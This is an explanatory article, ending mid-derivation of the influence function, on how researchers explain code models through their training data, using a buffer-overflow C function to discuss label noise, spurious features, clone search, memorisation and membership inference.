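# Explaining code models through their training data or through their internals

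## What code models are and where an explanation can be sought

Code models are machine-learning systems that take program code, or a request for code, as input and return a label, a summary or new code. Programmers use them to complete functions, write tests, search for security holes and guess which files contain bugs. Most current code models are neural networks whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output by reading those weights. According to *TokenScope* (2026), even researchers often cannot explain an individual piece of such a model's output. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, October 2025) measures explainability by how far a person can understand the reasons for a model's decision. Some researchers look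 for those reasons in the data the model learned from, in the code it received, or in the computation between input and output. Others prefer to replace the network with a model simple enough to read.

Code models fall into two overlapping families, classifiers and generators. Classifiers take a piece of code and return a label, such as vulnerable or safe, defective or clean, malware or not. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on vulnerability detection from leading software engineering and security venues and found that 88% of them pose the task as a yes/no question about a single function. Generators write code or text. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) lists completion, summarisation, translation between programming languages and question answering among their uses. A classifier makes only one decision per input for a researcher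 to explain, whereas a generator makes a new prediction for each token, so a function of 200 tokens contains 200 predictions to explain. The families overlap because a user can ask a generator whether a function is vulnerable and treat the reply as a label.

### A function with a buffer overflow

The following C function will serve as the example throughout.

```c
void save_name(char *name) {
    char buf[24];
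    strcpy(buf, name);
    write_log(buf);
}
```

The function reserves 24 bytes of memory, uses the library function `strcpy` to copy in a string from the caller, and passes the copy to a log. `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking how much room the destination has. A string of up to 23 characters fits with its zero byte, but a longer one overwrites whatever comes next in memory. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates the "classic buffer overflow" with almost the same code. The flaw can crash a program or let an attacker run their own code. The usual fix is to check the length first or use a copy function that accepts a limit.

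Suppose a classifier flags `save_name` as vulnerable. A security engineer would probably agree, but would add that the overflow can never happen if every caller cuts names to 20 characters. Risse and colleagues found that for more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets, nobody can tell whether the function is vulnerable without knowing how the rest of the program calls it. Classifiers still score well on those datasets, which raises the question of what they have learned to recognise.

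Before a network can process the function, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, short pieces such as `strcpy`, `buf` or an opening bracket. A parser can also turn the function into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the parts of a program nest according to the language's grammar. In the AST of `save_name`, the function definition is at the root. The declaration of `buf`, with its size, and the two calls are below it, and each call's arguments are below that call. Some code models take a tree or graph of this kind as input, but many receive only the tokens, in order.

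Training sets the network's weights. A training program feeds the network examples from a training corpus, the code and text it learns from, compares each output with the correct answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a generator, the correct answer is the next token in the corpus. For a vulnerability classifier, it is a label. Dataset builders commonly derive these labels from security patches, marking the version of a function before the fix as vulnerable. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Croft and colleagues that found between 20 and 71 percent of such labels inaccurate, along with many duplicated functions.

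The trained network passes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal representation. In an early layer, the numbers for `buf` may reflect little beyond the token itself. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding code, so the numbers for `buf` in the `strcpy` line can depend on the 24 in the line above.

### Four questions about one flag

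A researcher who wants to know why the classifier flagged `save_name` can ask at least four questions, each requiring a different kind of access.

| Where to look | Question about `save_name` | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which training examples taught the model to flag code like this? | The corpus; to estimate an example's effect, usually also the weights or the means to retrain |
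| Input | Which tokens or statements drove the flag? | Queries alone for some methods, weights for others |
| Internal representations | What does the network encode about the function, for instance the size of `buf`? | Weights |
| Transparent model | Could a model that a person can read have made the same decision? | A labelled dataset; queries as well, if the readable model should imitate the network |

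These answers can all be correct for the same prediction. The corpus might hold hundreds of vulnerable functions that call `strcpy`, the token `strcpy` might lead the model to flag the function, some pattern in the activations might track unbounded copies, and a decision tree with a single test for `strcpy` might return the same label. But one answer may not settle another. Even if a method finds `strcpy` decisive, the network might treat it as a copy without a length check or merely as a word that often appears in functions labeled "vulnerable". Distinguishing the two requires looking inside the network or running further tests on altered code.

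Model-agnostic explanation methods treat the model as a black box. They query it with changed inputs and record the outputs. This works for generators too. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, FeatureSHAP, for code generation and code summarisation. Model-specific methods need the weights, because they use gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each internal number) or read the activations directly.

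Outsiders usually have access to neither the weights nor the training corpus of the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and found that training data was among the topics on which they were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the indicators, several of which became harder to satisfy, but companies had also scored poorly on data in the two earlier editions. Releasing a model's weights does not mean releasing its corpus. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their models' weights but score only 32 and 26 on the index's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index covers general-purpose models rather than code models specifically, but many programmers now use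 general-purpose models to write code.

Outsiders can study how a closed model responds to changes in its input. If a developer has released a model's weights, outsiders can also study what that model computes internally. To trace an output to its training examples, researchers need a model whose developer published the training corpus, or one they trained themselves.

### Attribution, faithfulness and intervention

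The word "attribution" has three meanings in this literature. Training data attribution assigns responsibility for an output to particular training examples, often through an influence score, which estimates how much the output would change if one example were missing or carried more weight. Input attribution assigns responsibility to parts of the input, so `strcpy` in the example might receive a high score and `void` a low one. Authorship attribution identifies the programmer or AI model that wrote a piece of code. It is a classification task and does not explain a model's behaviour, so it is not discussed further here.

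An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, highlighting the `strcpy` call in `save_name` points to a real problem in the code and would seem reasonable to a security engineer, but it doesn't explain the classifier's output if the classifier flagged the function because it is short and contains the name `buf`. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a related measure, fidelity, as how accurately a readable model imitates the outputs of a black box. High fidelity doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. If every function that calls `strcpy` in a test set is also short, and no other function is, a rule that flags `strcpy` will agree perfectly with a network that responds only to length.

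Checking faithfulness is hard because, as *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* points out, code models have no established ground truth for interpretability. Many researchers instead test whether explanations agree with prior knowledge, such as the lines a human marked as faulty. In Cao and colleagues' table of common metrics, twenty studies do this, and eight test whether explanations match the model's behaviour. An explanation method can do well on a prior-knowledge test by pointing to what people expect, regardless of what the network used.

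The gap matters most where a model relies on a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in the dataset but is irrelevant to the task. Guidotti and colleagues retell a standard example in which a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the background. Many features of code could mislead a model in the same way, including variable names, function length and the habits of a particular project. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on word counts, and it matched the scores of far more complex vulnerability detectors.

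Their result is a correlation: words alone predict the labels in those datasets. A network could therefore have learned to use them, but the result does not establish that any given network did. Establishing that takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the data, the input or the activations, made to see what the model then does. With `save_name`, the obvious intervention is to rename `buf` to `x` and leave everything else alone. The program behaves exactly as before, so if the flag disappears, the name contributed to it.

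A detector that still flags code after one change to a feature may nevertheless rely on that feature. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) tested whether detectors relied on variable names and the names of library functions. Random renaming did not lower the detectors' performance, and the dependence appeared only under changes designed to expose it.

The opposite intervention repairs the flaw and leaves the surrounding code unchanged, for example by replacing `strcpy` with a copy that has a length limit. A detector that responds to the flaw should then stop flagging the code. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) made such changes to the inputs of five deep-learning detectors, which still predicted a vulnerability in about 84% of cases on average. When the changes kept the vulnerable feature intact, only about 2% altered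 the prediction. Together, these results suggest that the flags depended on something other than the flaw, although the second result alone would have looked like evidence of a robust detector.

Paired benchmarks apply the same test to real patches by setting each vulnerable function beside its repaired version. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports that on one of them, CWE-Trace, every model from one with 4 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored between 49 and 54 percent. It also cites a 2026 analysis that attributed the low scores to models giving the same answer for both functions in a pair. These models are small or older, but on two other paired benchmarks, models then considered frontier systems scored only four to six points away from open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

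### The size and shape of the field

Cao and colleagues narrowed 92,783 search results to 108 papers from 2012 to 2024, covering 23 software engineering tasks. Classification tasks are the most common, with defect prediction (19 papers), vulnerability detection (14), and malware and anomaly detection (12) making up about 42% of the total. Program synthesis has seven papers and code summarisation three, so there is much less evidence on generators, and a good deal of it was published after the review's cut-off.

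About 34% of the papers apply off-the-shelf tools, most of which change the input and observe how the output changes. Another 23% use transparent models, either in place of a network or as a readable approximation of one. About 20% draw on domain knowledge, for example by training the system to name the type of vulnerability or to retrieve similar bug reports. Developers may find this useful, but the system can correctly describe a buffer overflow even when the network flagged the code for some other reason. About 10% rely on attention weights, which govern how a network mixes information between tokens. The review also includes probes in this group, which are small models that researchers train to predict a known property from internal representations. The remaining 13% use methods built for one task or one type of network.

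The quality of testing varies. Cao and colleagues found that around 60% of the studies don't compare their method with any other, and nearly a third rely on anecdotal evidence or a user study alone. Only one of the 108 papers is a replication.

The review has no separate category for training data attribution. The closest example it describes is GPT2SP, a model that estimates how much work a programming task will take and supports each estimate with earlier tasks from the same project that share a key word and received the same estimate. These tasks give the user a precedent, but retrieving them does not measure whether they affected what the model learned.

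## Inspecting the training data and matching outputs to it

The training data is often the easiest part of a code model to examine. Researchers can count duplicates in a dataset, check its labels by hand, measure how well crude features predict those labels, and search the corpus for code that resembles an output. They can do all of this without retraining the model, and some of it without running the model.

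### Copies and wrong labels

Programmers often copy code, so the same function turns up in forks of a project, in bundled libraries and in successive versions of one file. If a dataset builder splits these functions at random into a training set and a test set, some test functions will have copies in the training set, and a model can label those from memory. Suppose a quarter of the test functions have such copies, and a classifier labels all of them correctly but only 60% of the others. Its measured accuracy is 70%, although it would reach only 60% on new code. Allamanis (2019) found in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* that duplication sometimes inflated reported scores by up to 100% compared with scores on a corpus without duplicates.

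The same code can also appear in more than one dataset. Many models train first on a large general corpus and then on a smaller dataset for one task, a second stage called fine-tuning. The general corpus may already contain functions from the task's test set, and removing duplicates within the task's own dataset will not catch them. In *On Inter-Dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, López, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one version of a model with the overlapping functions and one without them. They concluded that the overlap can distort evaluations and that the distortion depends on the fine-tuning technique.

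Some copies have contradictory labels. Suppose one patch repairs another function in the same file as `save_name`, and a later patch repairs `save_name` itself. A dataset builder who labels the repaired function vulnerable and the untouched functions safe will record `save_name` twice, first as safe and then as vulnerable. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of the vulnerable samples in ReVeal, a popular dataset, also appear there labelled safe.

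Other labels are wrong. Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul), and two of them independently read the patch behind each one, which took more than 150 hours. They confirmed a vulnerability in only 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Many errors came from patches that changed several functions when only one was at fault. For instance, if a programmer fixes `save_name` by adding a parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls it has to change too, and the builders' rule labels all the callers vulnerable.

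The same two researchers produced the evidence mentioned earlier that most of these functions cannot be judged without their context. The flaw in each of the 151 truly vulnerable functions depended on something outside the function, usually another function's return value or the arguments callers passed. The researchers also tried to invent a reasonable context in which each of 90 functions labelled safe would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. At first they agreed in 82% of cases on whether a function was vulnerable, and they settled the rest by discussion, so the exact percentages depend partly on their judgement.

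### What word counts can predict

To find out why detectors still score well on such datasets, Risse and colleagues built the word-count classifier mentioned earlier. For `save_name`, it would receive one `strcpy` and three occurrences of `buf`, but not their order. They used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

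Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are labeled vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier flags), and is low if either is low. The table also includes a baseline, the F1 of a program that flags every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | F1 of the leading model |
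|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | about 9% | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 47.9% | about 65% | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | about 10% | 11% | 48% |

The BigVul result is the most striking, because a word counter that ignores code structure comes within ten points of the best published detector. On Devign, F1 is not very informative, because flagging every function would score higher than the word counter and within about three points of the leading model. Accuracy is more informative there, at 63% for the word counter and 68% for the best detector, compared with 52% for labeling every function safe. On DiverseVul, the word counter did hardly better than flagging everything, so the leading model must have used information in that dataset that the word counter could not.

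So BigVul contains a shortcut, and Devign contains a weaker one. Two classifiers can have the same F1 and be right about different functions, so the scores alone don't show that a given deep network uses the shortcut. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the high scores. That claim is too strong, because the text of a function can change the odds of a vulnerability without determining whether there is one. A security engineer who had never seen the callers of `save_name` could still sensibly rate it as riskier than a function that adds two integers. A detector that had learned to make such estimates would beat chance for a legitimate reason. The word counter is still a useful baseline, and it is also relevant to whether a readable model could replace the network.

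### Scores on whole projects

If detectors had learned shortcuts peculiar to their datasets, they should do worse on code collected in another way. Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset called Real-Vul to resemble practical use, where a detector scans an entire project. They extracted every function from ten open-source projects, including Chromium and Linux, instead of only those near a security fix. They put the oldest 80% of the fixed vulnerabilities in the training set and the rest in the test set, so that detectors are tested on later flaws than those they learned from. They also removed contradictory copies by comparing hashes, short numbers computed from each function's text. The test set contains 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, which they call "uncertain" because some may hide unreported flaws.

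LineVul, a detector that reads code as a sequence of tokens, had an F1 of 90% on BigVul but 2% on Real-Vul. Two detectors that work on graphs of the code also fell, ReVeal from 38% to 17% and IVDetect from 24% to 2%. A third graph-based detector, DeepWukong, went from 93% to 2%, but those scores come from different models. The first was trained on artificial programs, and the researchers trained a new one on BigVul for the second test.

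LineVul did worse on Real-Vul partly because vulnerabilities are rare in whole projects. Its scores on BigVul imply that it wrongly flagged about 2 of every 1,000 functions without a vulnerability label. At that rate, it would have raised about 1,500 false alarms on Real-Vul, against some 930 correct flags, and its precision would have dropped from 96% to about 40%. Instead, it raised 114,629 false alarms, or roughly 125 per 1,000 functions, and its precision was 1%. The calculation is rough because LineVul reads code in chunks that may not match functions, but rarity alone cannot explain the result. LineVul flagged ordinary project code far more often than the comparison functions in BigVul. A detector that had learned features peculiar to BigVul would be expected to do this, although changes in the code over time could also have contributed.

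Retraining on Real-Vul had disappointing results. LineVul and DeepWukong learned to flag almost nothing, which is correct for more than 99% of functions. After Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the training set so that half of the functions were vulnerable, the four detectors had F1 scores between 2% and 36%. They then inserted dead code (statements that never affect the result) into the vulnerable training examples, and LineVul's F1 score rose from 20% to 46%. They present this as a remedy for overfitting to particular tokens, but the evidence for that diagnosis is weak. They used an input attribution tool to list the tokens that pushed LineVul towards a flag, and found no significant difference in how common these tokens were in false alarms and in correct flags (p = 0.13).

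The labels also limit what Real-Vul can show. It takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul, where Risse and colleagues could confirm only 39 of 100 labels, so a detector may lose points for not reporting flaws that never existed. The detectors are also old, and even the newest models that Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned, CodeLlama and Mixtral, date from 2023. Those two reached 42% and 46%. The paired benchmarks described earlier, which include somewhat later models, also gave scores near chance.

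### Rules that describe a model's errors

An overall score does not show where a model goes wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues broke their results down by type of flaw. The detectors did best on information leaks and unchecked input, and they caught none of the flaws in a group that includes system design problems. A breakdown like this depends on someone thinking of the right categories beforehand.

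*Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) automated the search. The method runs a trained model on a labelled dataset and replaces each label with a record of whether the model was right or wrong. It then looks for short combinations of readable attributes that pick out the wrong predictions. For a vulnerability detector, the attributes might include the length of a function and the library functions it calls. A resulting rule might be "calls `strcpy` and has fewer than ten lines", reported with the detector's error rates of 70% on such functions and 15% overall. `save_name` would fall under that rule, so an engineer would know to distrust the flag. The team tried the method on models in use at Facebook and improved the accuracy of some of them.

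A rule of this kind shows where the detector makes errors, but not why. Short functions that call `strcpy` might be hard for the detector because the training set contains few safe ones, or because their labels are wrong, and somebody has to read the data to find out. The method also can't express a pattern if it has no attribute for it. And if it tries thousands of combinations, some will fit the errors by chance, so a rule is trustworthy only if it also holds on data that wasn't used to find it.

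### Clones in generated code

Researchers can compare a generator's output directly with the training corpus because both are code. They usually borrow their categories from research on code clones, where copies are divided into four types. A Type 1 clone differs from the original only in spacing or comments. A Type 2 clone also has different names, such as `tmp` instead of `buf`. A Type 3 clone has extra, missing or altered statements. A Type 4 clone does the same thing with different code, such as a loop that copies one character at a time instead of a call to `strcpy`.

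*To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning Code from the Training Set?* (Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota, 2022) counted Type 1 clones in the output of a code completion model. About 10% of the model's short completions had a clone in the training set, but only about 0.1% of its long ones did. Short completions match more often because there are few ways to write a short fragment. A line that loops from 0 to `n` will match many files, so nobody can tell from the match where the model got it.

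### Searching a corpus for the source of an output

Searching for clones is the hard part of counting them in a modern corpus. The established tool is Winnowing, which underlies the plagiarism detector MOSS. It strips comments and spaces from a piece of code, cuts the remaining text into overlapping runs of five characters, and turns each run into a number. It then keeps the smallest of every four successive numbers, and these form the code's fingerprint. Two pieces of code that share any run of eight characters will have at least one fingerprint number in common. Renaming a variable changes only the numbers around that name. But search time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the corpus, and corpora now contain billions of snippets.

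*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents HybridSourceTracker (HST), which puts a faster filter in front of Winnowing. In advance, a 300-million-parameter network called SourceTracker converts every snippet in the corpus into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a database indexes these lists so that similar ones are quick to find. When a user submits a fragment, SourceTracker converts it the same way and the database returns the 100 snippets with the most similar lists. HST then fingerprints these candidates with Winnowing and ranks them by overlap, which is the number of fingerprint values the fragment and snippet share divided by the number that occur in either. The user receives a ranked list of possible sources, to which HST can attach authors and licences.

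SourceTracker learned to convert code into lists of numbers by training on pairs, each containing a 60-token fragment and the snippet it came from. Training made the two lists for each pair more similar and the lists for unrelated snippets less similar. In half of the pairs, a program first applied a renaming procedure to the fragment.

To test the system, the researchers cut fragments of various lengths from the corpus and checked how high the true source ranked in the results. They report the mean reciprocal rank, where a search scores 1 if the true source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows these averages as percentages for searches among 100,000 snippets.

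| Fragment length (tokens) | SourceTracker alone | Winnowing alone | HST | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

No method works well on fragments of 7 tokens, about a line and a half of code. At 30 tokens, roughly a function's first line plus one or two statements, HST performs as well as Winnowing. From 60 tokens on, it does better while searching far less of the corpus. Ranking the 100 candidates takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Gurioli and colleagues extrapolate from measurements on smaller collections that the database search would still take less than a second with billions of snippets. Accuracy could be lower at that scale, because their largest test had 100,000 snippets and each additional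 snippet is another possible wrong match.

OLMoTrace, in the last column, finds the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in the training corpus and ranks the documents that contain them. Gurioli and colleagues report that the production version searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes 4.5 seconds per query on average. Exact matching scores highest on the shortest fragments, which seldom contain a renamed variable. In longer ones, every new name breaks the match, and the remaining pieces appear in many files. The comparison may favor HST somewhat, because OLMoTrace's scores are for renamed fragments, whereas HST's come from a test that left half of the fragments unchanged. However, the gap at 60 tokens is 45 points, and HST's two components did about equally well on renamed and unchanged fragments when the researchers tested each alone.

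The renaming was mild. The program replaced only words of more than three letters that occur more than twice in a fragment, each with a probability of 20%. It would not change `save_name`, because `buf` is too short and no word of more than three letters occurs more than twice. Raising the probability to 60% lowered HST's average score only from 71.8% to 68.6%. However, a generator that adapts code to a user's project will often do more than rename variables, and the study did not cover Type 3 or Type 4 clones.

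Every query also had a right answer, because the researchers had cut it from the corpus. A real output may have no source, but HST will still return a ranked list. The researchers asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the wrongly retrieved snippets resembled the fragments. The average rose from 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest, which hardly fits the abstract's description of many of these snippets as "highly similar". Asking a coding assistant for its sources is not a safe alternative. Gurioli and colleagues cite a study by Bifolco and colleagues in which up to 48% of the links that Google's Gemini gave as sources for its code were unrelated to the code.

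### What a match leaves open

Suppose a generator writes `save_name`, and HST finds a nearly identical function in an old open-source project. The match shows that such code was available to the model during training and that the output resembles it, but not that the model would have written anything else without that project. The corpus may hold hundreds of similar functions, any of which would have had the same effect. Or the model may have assembled the function from common coding patterns, since a fixed buffer followed by `strcpy` is an obvious way to write it. A training example can also affect an output without resembling it. For instance, a style guide might lead the model to use short buffers by recommending them for names. Gurioli and colleagues themselves state that HST does not establish that a similarity results from memorisation.

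To measure how much one training example contributed to an output, a researcher would have to remove the example and retrain the model, or estimate the effect of doing so with an influence score. Checking whether a similar model that was not trained on the matching code also produces it takes less computation. If it does, there is little reason to attribute the output to the matching example.

### Memorisation with and without matching text

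Memorisation studies commonly begin with an extraction test, in which the researcher gives the model the opening of a training example and compares its continuation with the original. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) tested examples they had already identified as potentially extractable, and recovered 47% of them from CodeGen-Mono-16B, a model released in 2022. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang and colleagues (2024) let the model write without an opening and searched the training data for matches. Both studies looked for identical or nearly identical text.

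Code can keep its logic when almost every character changes, so a text search can miss copies. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) aims to find these copies. It defines a training function as functionally memorised if the model's version behaves like the original, its text differs substantially from the original, and a reference model that did not learn from this data fails to produce a version that behaves the same.

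The study required no new training because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. For OLMo-3, an open model, Meeus and colleagues used the checkpoint from before a late training stage as the reference and the one from after it as the target. They did the same with two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. They picked functions of 10 to 50 lines from the code used in the later stage, and a language model selected those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. Each checkpoint received a function's signature (its name and parameters) and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, and had to write the rest of the function.

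They judged behaviour by running the code. For `save_name`, this would mean supplying a stand-in for `write_log`, calling the original and the generated version with the same names, and recording what each one logs and whether it crashes. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 did this work for every function. It wrote ten inputs and had to show that at least eight of them ran on the original, that they exercised 80% of its lines, and that they led to at least two different results. Functional similarity is then the share of inputs on which both versions do exactly the same:

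similarity = (number of inputs with identical results) / (number of inputs)

A score of 0.8 or more counted as equivalence. The agent reached a verdict for about 90% of the functions, taking 2 minutes per function for Python and 5 for Rust.

In one example, a function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. Given only the signature, the target model wrote a differently organised function with the same values, and its outputs matched the original's on 80% of inputs. The reference model's version matched on none. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had functionally memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of the selected functions, depending on the language and the dataset, compared with 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3% to 0.5% for the older models. A text comparison would have missed 92% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and two thirds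 of those it did flag looked like the original but did not behave like it.

On C code, the 32-billion-parameter reference model already produced equivalent versions of up to 6.3% of the functions. Without the reference, the researchers would have counted these as memorised. Chance also affects the results, because a function can pass the test at one checkpoint and fail at the other for trivial reasons. In one set of Python functions, the target model reproduced 1.6% nearly word for word, including 0.5% that the reference did not. The reference reproduced 1.2%, which implies that it reproduced only about 0.1% that the target did not, so chance probably accounts for only a small part of the 0.5%.

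A larger worry, which Meeus and colleagues raise themselves, is that the target learned from much more than the functions under test. It may have become better at programming in general and worked out some of those functions afresh, though this is less plausible for a table of arbitrary values than for a routine calculation. The comparison shows the effect of a whole stage of training, not of any single function.

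The duplicates in the corpus support the same conclusion. In Python, the functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 close relatives in the training data (code with similar meaning but different wording). The functions it did not reproduce had 14. Those it reproduced nearly word for word had more textual copies, with an average of 4.8 against 0.2. When the corpus contains 83 variants of the same logic, there is probably no good way to single out one as the source of an output.

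Running every function is too slow for a large audit, so the researchers looked for substitutes. The best was to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge equivalence. It found 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Only about 2% of the functions in that test were equivalent, so roughly two in five of its flags would be false alarms.

### Testing whether code was in a closed corpus

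All of these searches need the training corpus. If the developer has not released it, an outsider can only try to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular piece of code. Most methods for doing this assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens of code it was trained on, so they need access to those probabilities, which developers of closed models often also withhold.

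Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine such methods on eight open code models, the largest with 33 billion parameters. They assembled 4,800 functions from corpora that developers had documented as training data, and 4,800 from GitHub repositories or commits created after the models' release. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training function above a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the Python functions, the simplest method, which averages the probabilities of all tokens, scored 0.61. Seven of the others scored lower, including two designed for code. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the outside functions, the simplest method correctly identifies about 11% of the training functions.

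One method, ReCaLL, stood out with a score of 0.80. It places outside code in front of the function and measures how much the model's predictions change. But both this outside code and the outside functions in the test dated from 2024 or later, and Li and colleagues suspect that this explains the high score. If they are right, ReCaLL was partly detecting the age of the code.

The same doubt applies to the other scores. The researchers chose many of the outside functions because they call newly introduced library functions, and an older model would assign low probability to those calls whatever its corpus contained. The CodeLlama results hint that this matters. No public document shows that Meta, its developer, trained it on either corpus in the test, yet the plain method scored higher on the two CodeLlama models than on any of the others. Meta may have used the same public code, or the method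 may respond to something other than membership.

Small edits weaken the signal further. Renaming the variables in the training functions lowered the plain method's score on the model StarCoder2-7B from 0.61 to 0.55. Replacing half of the lines with equivalent statements lowered it to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and lowered ReCaLL's score from 0.83 to 0.73.

A possible improvement is to ignore tokens that carry no information. For example, after `for x` in Python, the word `in` has to follow, so every model predicts it confidently whether or not it has seen the code. In *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled 47 such conventions from the Python manual and built a method, SynPrune, that leaves the predictable tokens out of the average. They report that, across four models, it improved the AUC by an average of 15.4% over earlier methods. However,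 their benchmark has the same weakness, because its training functions come from a corpus released in 2021 and its outside functions come from repositories created after January 2024.

Most of this guesswork would be unnecessary if providers disclosed their training data. As Gurioli and colleagues note, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary isn't detailed enough to check whether the data included a particular function.

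## Changing the training data and estimating the influence of examples

The most direct way to learn what a training example contributed to a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training the model again and comparing the two versions. Suppose the training set contains `copy_title`, a function that also calls `strcpy` and is labeled vulnerable. If a classifier retrained without `copy_title` no longer flags `save_name`, then `copy_title` contributed to the flag, which a search for similar code could only have suggested.

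The experiment takes too much computation to run for every example. Devign has 21,854 functions, so testing each of them once would take 21,854 training runs. Even that would not be enough, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and two models trained on the same data differ a little. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to this randomness.

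Leave-one-out retraining measures what an example adds to all the others, so a result of zero can also mislead. If the corpus holds dozens of variants of a function, like the duplicates that Meeus and colleagues counted, a model retrained without one of them still learns the same thing from the rest. Each variant may then appear to have no effect, even if removing them all would change the output.

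### Retraining on altered data

Retraining is practical when researchers change many examples at once, as López and colleagues did when they left out the functions that two datasets share. Such experiments measure the effect of the whole group, but not of any single example in it.

Researchers can also deliberately give some training examples random labels and check whether the model learns them. A random label has nothing to do with the code, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising the example. *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021) applies this method, taken from image recognition, to code models. It recounts that networks trained on two standard image collections reached their best training accuracy within about 50 passes through the data, however much noise the data contained. High training accuracy therefore does not show that a network has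 learned the task. This matters for vulnerability datasets, which contain many wrong labels that a large network may be able to fit along with the right ones.

A researcher can also withhold every example of one kind. To test whether the flag on `save_name` depends on training examples that use `strcpy`, one would delete every function that calls `strcpy` and retrain. If the new classifier still flags `save_name`, it must have generalised from other code, perhaps from functions that call `strcat`, which also copies without checking the length. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a similar experiment on natural language, in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases built like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The model still handled the construction because related phrases remained. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study by Oba and colleagues in which models failed to generalise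 from such indirect evidence. Deleting the obvious examples may therefore change a model's behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on what else the corpus contains.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from a single trained model. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, the model's error on example z when its weights are θ. Training on n examples looks for the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. At that minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out:

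(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) = 0

Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. The minimum moves to a new place, θ(ε), where the gradients again cancel out:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The sum then contributes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The extra term contributes ∇L(z, θ*). This gives

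H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

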